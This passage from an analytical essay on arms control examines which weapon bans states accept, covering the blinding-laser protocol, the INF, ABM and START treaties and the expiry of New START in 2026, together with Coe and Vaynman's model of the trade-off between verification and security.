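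The timing suggests that the protocol ended the weapon program, but the dates alone can't establish this. The army had justified the weapon as a way of attacking optics, which the protocol allows, and the Pentagon had changed its policy weeks before the text was final. The approaching conference may have prompted the new policy, or human rights groups, which had campaigned against these lasers all year, may have prompted both.

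China's case makes it harder to argue that states gave up nothing by joining the protocol. In 1995 the Chinese state arms company Norinco was advertising a portable laser, the ZM-87, as able to injure an enemy's eyes at a range of two to three kilometres, which is very close to what the protocol forbids. China joined the protocol in 1998 and reportedly stopped making the device around 2000. It gave up a product it had built and hoped to export, though not one its army relied on.

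Watts thinks a blinding laser offered little that a rifle did not. Gravity and wind do not bend its beam, but it still needs a clear line of sight and reaches no target that other weapons cannot. Scharre and Lamberth disagree. They think blinding lasers have obvious military value and that many armies could build them. They explain the protocol's success largely by its narrowness, since armies can still use dazzlers, which also take an enemy soldier out of the fight, at least for a while. On both accounts, states gave up little. They probably gave up more than the superpowers did in Antarctica, because a dazzled soldier recovers and so a dazzler does not fully replace a blinding laser.

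### Myrdal's charge

Alva Myrdal ran Swedish disarmament policy from 1962 to 1973 and represented Sweden at the Geneva talks, where governments negotiated the Seabed Treaty. Myrdal thought the results were poor because the superpowers agreed with each other too well, which is nearly the opposite of Gray's view that hostile states cannot agree on anything that matters.

*New Roads to Disarmament* (Myrdal, 1967), a paper given in Warsaw, Belgrade and Zagreb, set out many of the ideas that went into *The Game of Disarmament* (1976), Myrdal's book on how the United States and Russia "run the arms race". A scholarly review summarised the book's thesis as being that the two superpowers were playing a "vicious and cynical game" against the rest of the world. Kirkus Reviews reported that Myrdal blamed both equally for the danger of nuclear war, but held that the United States had started the build-up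 and wrecked several chances to reverse it. Mary Kaldor, in a reflection published by Uppsala University (2026), explains the title by saying that disarmament was a game for the superpowers but deadly real for everyone else. Kaldor's favourite of Myrdal's images was of two Vikings bound together by a belt and destined to fight a duel.

Treaties that banned only weapons neither side wanted fit this argument well, because they gave both governments something to show an impatient world while the expensive programmes continued. The seabed papers support part of this. The two measures at the top of the Geneva agenda would have interfered with work that both superpowers were doing, and an American official set them aside for one that would not. In October 1969 Washington and Moscow presented a joint draft, and smaller states then had to bargain for changes to it.

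The same papers also contain evidence against a conspiracy. The Soviet draft targeted American listening devices, and the Joint Chiefs opposed even the mildest version of the ban in 1968 and 1969, which would be odd if they had thought it was a harmless show. Two governments can each settle separately, after much internal argument, on the item that restricts them least, and the outcome will look much like collusion. Myrdal's description of the results is better supported than the motive she alleged.

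### Which weapons tolerate a ban?

Watts reviews the laws of war, from medieval rules on crossbows to modern treaties, and identifies six traits of a weapon that help predict whether states will accept limits on it.

The most important factor is effectiveness, by which Watts means either reaching targets that nothing else can reach or helping to win the war outright. Legal limits on using nuclear weapons are hard to establish because the weapons could bring victory or deter attack, and incendiary weapons are hard to restrict because they can reach soldiers in bunkers and caves. Weapons are also hard to ban if they are widely deployed or threaten the existing military order. Weapons of the latter kind have nearly always reached the battlefield, whatever the established powers wanted. Weapons that cause ordinary wounds are harder to ban because army surgeons can treat the injuries, whereas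 fragments that X-rays cannot detect proved easy to prohibit. Public notoriety makes a weapon easier to ban. Novelty has had mixed effects, as states accepted early limits on gas and on bombing from balloons but resisted early limits on submarines.

Blinding lasers fit this scheme well. No army had fielded them, the wounds they caused were gruesome and untreatable, and Watts judged that they added little to what soldiers already had. The scheme covers weapons and how armies use them, so it applies less directly to bans on places, but Antarctic bases and seabed missiles would also score low on effectiveness and deployment.

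It is hard to judge a weapon's effectiveness without being influenced by whether it was banned. Watts suggests that the bans on chemical weapons may reflect the weapons' weakness as much as their cruelty. Scharre and Lamberth in effect disagree, arguing that gas is useful even when it kills nobody because it forces the enemy to fight in masks that restrict breathing and spoil their aim. If the existence of a ban influences the judgement that a weapon was not worth having, the theory will always seem correct. The seabed papers avoid this problem because the Pentagon recorded its view of seabed weapons before there was a treaty.

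Those papers also show why an untried weapon can be either easy or hard to ban. The civilians argued that nobody needed missiles on the seabed, and the Chiefs replied that it was too early to know. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, applies the six traits to weapons that select and attack targets on their own. He expects states to resist a meaningful treaty in the near term, largely because they are unsure how effective such weapons will be. He concedes that politics, timing and even personalities can outweigh any trait of the weapon, and that states may accept limits on a weapon's use even if they won't ban it.

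### The proposals that failed

Scharre and Lamberth offer the widest comparison, the one that might seem able to test whether bans on what neither side wanted are overrepresented. They sort the influences on arms control into desirability and feasibility. Desirability weighs a weapon's military value against its horribleness, which includes cruelty, danger to civilians and threats to stability. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can obey it in war, whether they can see that others are obeying, and how many states have to join.

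They consider military value the most important of these influences on whether states want a ban. Their observation that most successful bans concern weapons that are not particularly effective sounds like the sceptics' claim, but they add that it is an oversimplification to think states never ban a useful weapon. They think fear of retaliation in kind does more than law to sustain a ban in wartime.

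Their appendix has 44 entries, from ancient Indian rules on poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. Six count as failed or unsuccessful, including the medieval ban on crossbows, the 1899 declaration on gas shells and the 1907 rule against bombing undefended cities. A few more were short-lived or later collapsed.

In five of the six cases, though, somebody adopted a rule that then failed to restrain people. Only the proposed ban on submarines, which Russia put forward in 1899 and Britain in the early 1920s, never became law. One rejected proposal in 44 entries is too few to show whether states tend to adopt the bans that require the smallest military sacrifice. The appendix is better suited to studying which bans last once they exist.

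Scharre and Lamberth count a measure as successful when it restrains what states do. They mark the Antarctic, seabed, environmental and laser agreements as successes, and their evidence for the environmental ban is that militaries have not developed the weapons. Like a high compliance rate, that evidence doesn't show that the ban restrained anyone, because states may not have wanted the weapons anyway.

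A full list of rejected bans would also surprise the sceptics, because it would include some whose fate depended on more than whether armies wanted the weapon. Watts mentions a British proposal at the League of Nations disarmament conference of 1932–34 to outlaw incendiary weapons, including flamethrowers. Every state present reportedly supported it, and it failed only because the whole conference failed. Sweden's proposed ban on blinding lasers failed in one negotiation and succeeded in another 15 years later, with narrower wording and a much louder campaign behind it.

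The Geneva agenda of 1969 is a very small sample but a suitable one, because it lists proposals before anyone knew their fate. The four proposals were a complete ban on nuclear tests, a halt to producing nuclear material for weapons, a Soviet plan to demilitarise the seabed fully, and an American plan to exclude only weapons of mass destruction from it. The first three would have stopped something that at least one superpower was doing. The American seabed plan would have stopped nothing, and it became a treaty within two years. States did not sign a complete test ban until 1996, and they have still not agreed to stop producing nuclear material for weapons.

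## Have rivals ever given up weapons they valued?

In its absolute form, the sceptics' claim is that rivals accept only bans that require no military sacrifice. One good counterexample would disprove it, and six agreements are the usual candidates. Together they limited battleships, tanks, missile defences and nuclear missiles, which armed forces had already built or were trying to build.

| Agreement | Main limits | Kind of limit |
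|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleships and battle cruisers: 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, 175,000 each for France and Italy | Ceiling, with a ten-year halt to most new construction |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles: about 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet | Ceiling |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Two defended sites each, with 100 interceptors per site; one site each from 1974 | Ceiling on sites, ban on nationwide defences |
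| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | All American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Ban |
| Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty, 1990 | For each alliance: 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft, 2,000 attack helicopters | Ceiling |
| START I, 1991 | 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads each, under the treaty's counting rules | Ceiling |

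Giving up many weapons proves little if a state would have done so anyway. Sceptics argue that the weapons in these cases were obsolete or redundant, that others could replace them, or that missile defence did not yet work. These objections fit some of the six cases much better than others.

### Battleships for bases

In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a naval conference in Washington by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan scrap 66 battleships and battle cruisers they had built, begun or planned. Fifteen were American ships under construction, on which the country had already spent more than $330 million. The treaty signed in February 1922 kept most of his plan.

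Admirals then judged a navy by its battleships, although aircraft carriers undermined that idea twenty years later. Japan's naval experts wanted 70 per cent of American tonnage, which they considered the minimum for defending their home waters, but their government settled for 60. Japan refused to scrap the *Mutsu*, a new battleship on Hughes's list. To balance that ship, the United States finished two that Hughes had offered to give up, and Britain won permission to build two new ones.

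Tokyo accepted the lower figure partly because the United States promised in return not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific. Maurer (2018) notes in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that this gave Japan a substantial advantage in Northeast Asia. Both governments also wanted to save money. Japan's navy was taking roughly a third of the national budget, and Congress had lost much of its enthusiasm for the American building programme.

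The United States therefore probably gave up less under the treaty than Hughes's list suggests, since Congress might have cancelled some of the ships anyway. Japan's sacrifice is harder to discount, because its parliament had approved the money in 1920 for a fleet of eight modern battleships and eight battle cruisers, and the treaty ended that plan. Japan might eventually have had to trim the plan to save money, but it had not yet done so.

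*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) finds that the interwar naval treaties limited competition in large warships until the mid-1930s, while other arming continued. Navies spent more on cruisers, for instance. A cruiser could do some of a battleship's work but was unlikely to beat one in a fight, so it replaced only part of what the navies had given up.

### Missile defence and the search for advantage

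Maurer argues more broadly that people want different things from arms control. Some hope for disarmament. Others want stability, meaning a balance in which neither side gains by striking first. Still others want advantage, and seek limits that restrain a rival more than their own side. Maurer does not dismiss this last aim as cynicism, because someone who thinks aggressive states cause wars can reasonably believe that keeping such a state weaker will prevent war.

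The search for advantage helps explain why a state that is neither foolish nor friendly might give up something valuable. Each side may think the other is losing more. The two may value different things, as in 1922, or each may expect the balance to shift in its favour later.

Maurer's main example is the ABM Treaty. In March 1969 Melvin Laird, President Nixon's defence secretary, proposed a missile defence system called Safeguard, with 12 sites across the United States. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce defences far better than anything the Soviet Union could build. In August the Senate split 50–50 on funding the first phase, and the vice-president broke the tie in its favour. By autumn Laird and Packard had concluded that they would not get all 12 sites soon, so they began to favour a strict treaty that would limit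 the Soviet Union to two sites, the number Congress had approved for the United States.

In the summer of 1970, a Senate debate suggested that Congress might fund more interceptor sites if they protected missile fields, so the Pentagon tried to revise an offer that the Soviet Union had already accepted in principle. American negotiators asked for four sites to the Soviet Union's one, then lowered their request to two. The Pentagon next wanted thousands of interceptors, with some beside every missile silo, while the Soviet Union kept its single site at Moscow. Nixon refused because he had decided that the Soviet Union would accept only equal numbers.

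This is good evidence that the Pentagon's civilian leaders wanted what the treaty restricted. So did General Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs during the seabed debate, who had argued that any agreement must allow all 12 sites. The episode also complicates Trachtenberg's view that Moscow used the treaty to hold back American technology, because some of the Americans who shaped the treaty meant to hold back the Soviet Union until their own technology and Congress were ready. They insisted on the right to do research and limited testing, and on a clause that let either side withdraw.

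The objection that missile defence did not yet work is strong when applied to the 1972 system. The United States finished one Safeguard site, in North Dakota, in 1975, and the House of Representatives voted to close it the day after it became fully operational. Forgoing more sites like it was no great loss. But Laird and Packard wanted the better systems they expected to follow, so a treaty that delayed those systems was a loss to them, though a very uncertain one. It is less clear that the treaty caused the delay, since Congress was already obstructing missile defence.

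The interim agreement on offensive missiles, signed the same day, is weaker evidence against the sceptics. It left the Soviet Union with over 500 more land-based launchers than the United States, but the United States conceded less than that gap suggests because it had no programme to build more. It was instead fitting several warheads to each missile, which the agreement did not restrict. Maurer recounts that in a memorandum of May 1969, Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger had hoped for a deal that preserved "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". The freeze on launchers probably did more to slow the Soviet Union, which had been digging new silos rapidly, though Soviet designers soon turned to multiple warheads too.

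### The missiles in Europe

The INF Treaty is the hardest case for sceptics to explain. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach any capital in western Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles in response, 108 of them Pershing IIs and the rest cruise missiles. It also offered to negotiate limits on both sides' weapons. The Pershing II alarmed Soviet leaders, who feared it could strike Moscow with almost no warning.

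Talks between 1980 and 1983 failed. President Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own, but Moscow saw no reason to give up existing missiles in exchange for ones that had not arrived. It also wanted to count British and French weapons. In 1982 the chief negotiators, Yuli Kvitsinsky and Paul Nitze, worked out a compromise during a walk in the Swiss woods that would have left each side 75 launchers in Europe. Both governments turned it down. The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, as the first American missiles reached their bases.

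Coe and Vaynman attribute the failure mainly to inspections. Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, but crews could move the SS-20 at night, so the United States wanted the right to enter almost any missile-related site at any time. Soviet officials thought inspectors would use such visits to "discover the strengths, weaknesses, and vital characteristics of Soviet weapons". They did fear this, but the 1983 talks would probably have failed anyway because of the disagreement over numbers. Inspections became the central problem later, when both sides wanted a deal.

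By the time talks resumed in 1985, the Soviet Union was facing missiles deployed in response to its SS-20. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power that March, also wanted to reduce military spending. He dropped the demand to count British and French weapons, and in February 1987 he stopped insisting that a deal on these missiles wait for limits on American research into space-based defences.

Meanwhile, US officials were having doubts about their own inspection plan. Soviet inspectors with the same rights as American ones could have studied American stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods. Officials nicknamed the plan "Fruit Loops" because it would have let a Soviet team demand to see the factory where Kellogg's made the cereal. Coe and Vaynman record in an appendix to their article that the CIA recommended having no on-site inspections at all.

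One Soviet plant made both the banned SS-20 and the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty would allow, and the two had identical first stages. Inspectors who opened every canister leaving the plant would have found any SS-20s, but they would also have learned a good deal about the SS-25.

In late 1983 the Pentagon had asked Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, to look for ways to monitor factory gates, and from 1986 Sandia worked on specific designs and built a full-scale test site. Its engineers chose an X-ray scanner at the plant's exit, which measured the missile's second stage through the closed canister. The second stages of the two missiles differed in size, so inspectors could tell them apart without seeing much else. Each side let the other monitor the gates of one plant, visit declared sites at short notice, and watch its missiles being destroyed. Both knew that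 the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. Moscow remained nervous about the scanner, and later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about secrecy. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, came to think that much of the resistance to inspections was meant to hide weakness and inadequacy. In August 1986 the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces. Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, objected that foreigners would "see all that shame" in the disorganised Soviet divisions, but the politicians overruled him. By 1987 Soviet negotiators were offering to let inspectors inside missile factories, when the Americans asked only to stand at the gates. Some of these offers were probably bluffs. Despite these offers, verification was the last big dispute, and ministers were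 still arguing about it less than a month before Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty that December.

By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and obsolescence explains very little of why they did so. Only about 155 of the Soviet missiles were old models from the 1950s and early 1960s, while 654 were SS-20s and 239 were SS-23s, a short-range missile that the army had only recently begun to deploy. Soviet generals insisted that the SS-23 could fly no more than 400 km, which would have put it outside the ban, and they resented Gorbachev for giving it up. General Bernard Rogers, NATO's supreme commander until June 1987, argued publicly against trading away the American missiles.

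The sceptics' stronger argument is that other weapons could do the same job, though the substitutes were imperfect. Both countries kept nuclear missiles on submarines and aircraft, and Soviet intercontinental missiles could reach Europe. The treaty even let each side remove the warheads before destroying the missiles. But NATO lost its only missile that could reach the Soviet Union from western Europe within minutes, and the Soviet Union lost a large mobile force built for war in Europe and Asia. The United States later accused Russia of developing a new land-based cruise missile in the banned range, and left the treaty in 2019. If the accusation was right, Russia wanted such a missile enough to risk the treaty, even though it had plenty of other missiles.

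Egel and Vaynman's *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (2021) cites the INF Treaty as evidence that rivals can make agreements when relations are tense, and adds that unresolved Soviet violations of earlier agreements did not prevent it. Gray could fairly answer that relations were improving by 1987, after two summits between Reagan and Gorbachev. Soviet motives are harder to explain with his theory. Fear of the Pershing II gave Moscow a strong reason to sign, and that fear came from the same hostility that, according to his theory, should have made agreement impossible.

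### Tanks and heavy missiles

The Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty set equal weapons limits for NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. The Pact had much more equipment, so it had to make far larger cuts. By the end of 1995 the treaty's members had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 tanks, guns and other weapons.

The Soviet army tried hard to keep its weapons, which shows that it still had a use for them. Before the signing in November 1990, it moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Ural mountains, outside the area the treaty covered. The Soviet government then claimed that the limits did not apply to three army divisions because it had reassigned them to coastal defence under the navy. It dropped this claim the following year.

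The treaty's own effect is less clear. Gorbachev had announced in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would remove 10,000 tanks from Europe on its own. By the time of the signing, most of eastern Europe's communist governments had fallen, and Moscow had agreed to withdraw its troops from Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Germany. Shortage of money and the end of the Cold War would have produced many of the cuts anyway. But without the treaty, Moscow could have massed the returning forces in the western Soviet Union. Russian commanders complained through much of the 1990s about the treaty's limits on what they could station in the north and south of the country.

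START I raises the same problem, but Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on some of its limits four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. At their Washington summit in December 1987, they agreed to limit each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers, 6,000 warheads and 154 heavy missiles. The heavy missile was the Soviet SS-18, which carried up to ten warheads and worried American planners more than any other weapon. The Soviet Union had 308, so Gorbachev was agreeing to give up half of them. Poverty might eventually have forced Russia to retire as many, but it was not why he agreed in 1987.

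The treaties' effect on American missiles is easier to overstate. The United States retired the Peacekeeper, its most powerful land-based missile, in 2005, even though START II, the treaty that would have required this, never took effect. The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* credits arms control with the early retirement, but the reason was presumably that the United States no longer thought the missile worth the expense.

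### More ceilings than bans

Of the six agreements, only the INF Treaty abolished a whole class of weapon that both sides had deployed. The Washington treaty stopped most battleship construction, but only for ten years. The ABM Treaty banned nationwide defences, which neither side was close to having. The rest set ceilings. A state under a ceiling can keep its best weapons and scrap the ones it values least, so even a deep cut in numbers may weaken it less than one would expect.

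Sceptics can therefore still say that rivals rarely *abolish* a weapon they both value, and these cases support that. The INF Treaty is a counterexample to the stronger claim that rivals never do so. Even if its missiles were partly replaceable, part of what they did was lost. If the stronger claim covers ceilings as well as bans, Japan's battleships and the Soviet Union's tanks and heavy missiles are also counterexamples. The American half of SALT I is not, and the ABM Treaty is at best a doubtful one.

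The INF Treaty may have been able to ban missiles outright partly because its scope was narrow. It covered only missiles launched from land, within a fixed band of ranges, which left each side enough other nuclear weapons to feel safe. A ban on every nuclear missile that could reach Europe would have required each side to give up far more.

### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026 and, unlike most of the older cases, shows what a state does soon after a ceiling disappears. The treaty limited each side's warheads and allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers. To comply, the United States cut the missiles on each of its 14 Ohio-class submarines from 24 to 20, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Its 400 land-based Minuteman missiles each carried one warhead, though they were built for three, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in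 *Air Force Ready to Deploy More Nukes Once Arms Control Treaty Ends*. The air force had begun removing those warheads under earlier agreements.

These limits did constrain American forces, but they are easier to reverse than scrapping weapons. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, explains that both countries could add many warheads to the missiles they already have. It also explains that both had planned their new weapons on the assumption that neither would exceed the treaty's levels. The treaty may have shaped what each side wanted, or its limits may have happened to suit them. The first American moves suggest that the United States had begun to want more than the limits allowed. Within five days of the treaty's expiry, according to Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026), the navy had started to load more missiles onto some submarines.

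Russia had stopped implementing New START in 2023, but President Putin offered to respect its central limits for another year, and President Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that a deal with Russia alone no longer made sense because China had gone from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, in figures quoted by the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months. No public agreement followed, and in December the United States was still not negotiating arms control with Russia or China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

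On 19 November 2026, the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The last limit on weapons that rivals valued had lapsed nine months earlier, and the declaration did not require any of the three countries to give up weapons. The leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable and agreed on no steps towards limits. Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

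A bargain requiring larger military concessions also came up that day. Trump told Fox News that when he asked China to stop building nuclear weapons, the Chinese asked whether he would cut 2,000 American ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). He called such a cut "a hard thing to do for me".

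## Does military value block agreement, or the difficulty of checking compliance?

Trump's reply suggests that the weapons themselves were the obstacle, since he did not want to give up 2,000 of them. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think that wanting a weapon is seldom enough to prevent a deal. Arming is expensive, so if two rivals could each see everything the other did, both would gain by agreeing to the outcome an arms race would have produced and skipping the race. Coe and Vaynman argue that deals are rare because each side must let the other see enough to be sure it is complying, and an enemy who sees that much may also learn how to win a war.

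### A deal without inspectors

Their model has two states in a dispute, for example over territory. One of them, the arming state, could build a new weapon. The other, the monitor, tries to find out whether it is doing so. (Their appendix shows that the results are similar when both states can arm and both can monitor.)

At the start of each short period, the monitor either offers a division of whatever is in dispute or ends the game with a destructive or expensive step, such as attacking or building weapons of its own. The arming state decides whether to admit inspectors, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict. If the arming state accepts, it can still invest secretly in the weapon. Each attempt costs money and may fail. A success becomes known at once, because a newly armed state wants to use its strength as leverage, but the monitor may never learn of a failed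 attempt.

Without a deal, the arming state keeps trying to arm, and the monitor either tolerates this or responds by building weapons of its own or using force, both of which waste resources. Under a deal, the arming state holds back from arming, and the monitor rewards it with a better share of what they are disputing.

In the simplest deal there are no inspectors, and the monitor relies on unilateral monitoring, which means checking a rival's compliance by its own means, such as satellites and spies. Such a deal is possible if

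δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

Here δ is the discount factor, as in the tariff model. One period's investment costs k and produces the weapon with probability λ. If the investment fails, the monitor detects the attempt with probability τ. S is the surplus the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war. G is how much more the arming state gets from becoming armed than from being caught and punished.

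The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain minus the cost of trying. The left side is the expected punishment. A state that cheats loses its share of the surplus, at most S, if it succeeds or if it fails and the monitor notices.

If δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, k = 0.05 and S = 1.5, the left side is 0.1425 + 1.2825τ. The chance of detection needed for a deal depends on how much the weapon is worth.

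| Gain from becoming armed (G) | Temptation to cheat (right side) | Detection chance needed per period (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.0025 | None |
| 2 | 0.14 | None |
| 6 | 0.52 | About 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.90 | About 0.59 |

A state that would gain 2 from the weapon would build it if free to, but a deal can stop it without any monitoring, because a state that succeeded would reveal its cheating and lose its reward. Once the gain reaches 6, the monitor also needs a fair chance of catching failed attempts.

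The first row is the militarily costless ban. An attempt has an expected benefit of 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0475 and a cost of 0.05, so the state would not try even without a deal. Coe and Vaynman exclude this case at the start, calling it "uninteresting". Strictly, S should be zero because there is no arms race to avoid, but the condition still holds, since zero is greater than −0.0025. The ban is self-enforcing and benefits nobody, like the tariff cut of zero in the trade model. Their theory therefore explains which wanted weapons states can limit, but not why states ban unwanted ones.

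### Why inspection can be dangerous

A state whose rival has poor satellites and few spies can make a deal possible by admitting inspectors, who raise the chance of detecting cheating. But inspectors can also recruit agents, help to organise a coup or note which buildings to bomb. If the rival learns enough, it may do better by attacking than by keeping the deal. The state can foresee this and refuse to let the inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off.

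An open deal, meaning one with inspections, therefore has a minimum and a maximum detection chance. Suppose the weapon is worth 6 and the monitor's spies give it a detection chance of 0.15. Inspections must raise that to about 0.29. If the arming state can safely allow 0.4, the two states can negotiate a level between 0.29 and 0.4. If it can safely allow only 0.2, they will arm or fight, although both would prefer a deal.

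The model also implies that a state's secrecy is poor evidence of cheating. Without a deal, everyone knows that the arming state is arming, so it refuses inspectors solely to protect itself in case of war.

The model predicts that rivals would always reach a deal, however valuable the weapon, if inspections showed perfectly whether each side was complying and revealed nothing else. A violation would then leave both sides where they would have been without a deal, so neither would risk anything by trying one. This prediction depends on the monitoring state being able to offer concessions elsewhere in the dispute in return for restraint. A government that cannot compromise over a border or an ally has less to offer, so the weapon's value could block a deal even if inspectors could easily check compliance.

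### Armies, missiles and palaces

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and could be tracked during construction by spies and newspapers. They never agreed on limits for armies or aircraft. Conscription allowed a country to expand its army quickly, and a factory that built airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have dealt with both problems, since Allied officials had supervised German disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and the British and French governments thought it had worked.

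Britain would not accept the same treatment. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had sunk to "a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. American officials feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

The British worry fits the model only loosely. Britain was less concerned about an attack than about France realising that Britain could not keep its Locarno Treaty promise to defend France against Germany. France also wanted inspections to keep Germany militarily inferior, and a recovering Germany had reason to object to that no matter who did the inspecting.

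In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both superpowers' missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with inspections on each other's territory. Moscow refused to admit inspectors. American officials privately had doubts too, because inspections of the re-entry vehicles that carry warheads might have shown Soviet experts how American warheads were built to get past defences. In 1972, SALT I limited launchers, which satellites could count without inspectors on the ground. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the agreement, but in an appendix note they give another reason for the earlier Soviet refusal. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, whereas by 1972 it had more land-based launchers. The comparison therefore can't show whether the improvement in satellites or the shift in the balance of weapons mattered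 more.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the inspectors, and Coe and Vaynman draw on research by Gregory Koblentz to explain why. Washington was also supporting attempts to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact plotters. Iraq's Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the country's weapons and keeping Saddam alive. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites such as this office's premises or Saddam's palaces. In recordings captured later, Saddam and his officials discussed whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime.

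American leaders took Iraq's obstruction as a sign of guilt. In 2002 their intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing the weapons, based almost entirely on the presumption that Iraq was good enough at concealment to leave no evidence. The episode also weakens one remedy suggested by Coe and Vaynman, having a neutral third party monitor a state and report only whether it is complying. The CIA infiltrated the inspectors in Iraq even though they worked for the United Nations.

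Coe and Vaynman go further and say that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. That is true only if Washington cared mainly about the weapons. If it also wanted Saddam gone for other reasons, a fully open Iraq might have been easier to overthrow.

They point out that the arms races in their three settings account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The figure shows that the cases are important, but it doesn't measure how much of that spending better inspections would have prevented.

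### What would count against the theory

A deal without inspectors on a weapon that was tempting to build and easy to hide would contradict the theory. So would a deal whose inspections both sides thought dangerous, or a failure to limit a weapon that each side could easily monitor. To test the theory against such cases, historians need to know what officials believed before the outcome. Otherwise they can call the trade-off severe whenever talks fail and mild whenever they succeed.

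The United States and China have no agreement limiting aircraft carriers or missile silos, even though satellites can count both and neither is quick to build. According to the theory, such weapons should be among the easiest to control. China's smaller nuclear arsenal is a more likely explanation for the lack of agreement than any difficulty in counting it. Vaynman herself has accepted in later work that China seems unwilling to consider limits until it catches up.

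Official statements can also mislead. According to Coe and Vaynman's appendix, American negotiators sometimes proposed inspections that the United States would have considered unsafe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse and lose the moral high ground. A state that argues about inspectors may therefore simply be unwilling to give up weapons.

Coe and Vaynman have a good answer to one rival explanation, that domestic politics blocked agreement. Hawks and doves in Washington disagreed about how likely the Soviet Union was to cheat and how much cheating would matter. But if inspections had carried no risk, both governments could have accepted enough inspection to satisfy the most suspicious senator.

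### Weapons that look like civilian machines

This trade-off is much harsher for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe that nearly every military technology has a civilian counterpart, and they propose two tests.

The first is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like commercial ones. A deal needs more monitoring when the uses are harder to tell apart. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. An inspector at a uranium plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, while one at a drone factory may learn about many other drones, their weaknesses and the trade secrets behind them.

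They examined 24 technologies. Some changed character over time, which gave them 29 cases.

| Military and civilian uses | How widely used | Cases | Examples | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrowly | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites | Agreements with several kinds of monitoring |
| Easy to tell apart | Widely | 16 | Warships, tanks, military aircraft | Many agreements, with restricted inspections or none |
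| Hard to tell apart | Narrowly | 6 | Nuclear material, chemical weapons | Some agreements, with a narrow scope or intrusive inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Widely | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970 | Almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone". Their best evidence is the talks on anti-satellite weapons, which can be compared with the missile talks the superpowers held in the same years. The superpowers signed SALT II, the missile treaty, in June 1979 but could not agree about space. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was civilian but struggled to find a way to prove it. Two more rounds of talks failed in the 1980s. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress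 that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might expose too much about American satellites.

The two tests also give a different account of the failed missile freeze. In the early 1960s American intelligence could find the main Soviet launch sites, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for missiles and space flight. By 1971 its missiles were in silos, and its space rockets were larger and looked different. On this account, the missiles had become easier to recognise, whether or not satellites had improved. The later success therefore has three plausible explanations: better satellites, more recognisable missiles, and the Soviet Union's catching up in numbers.

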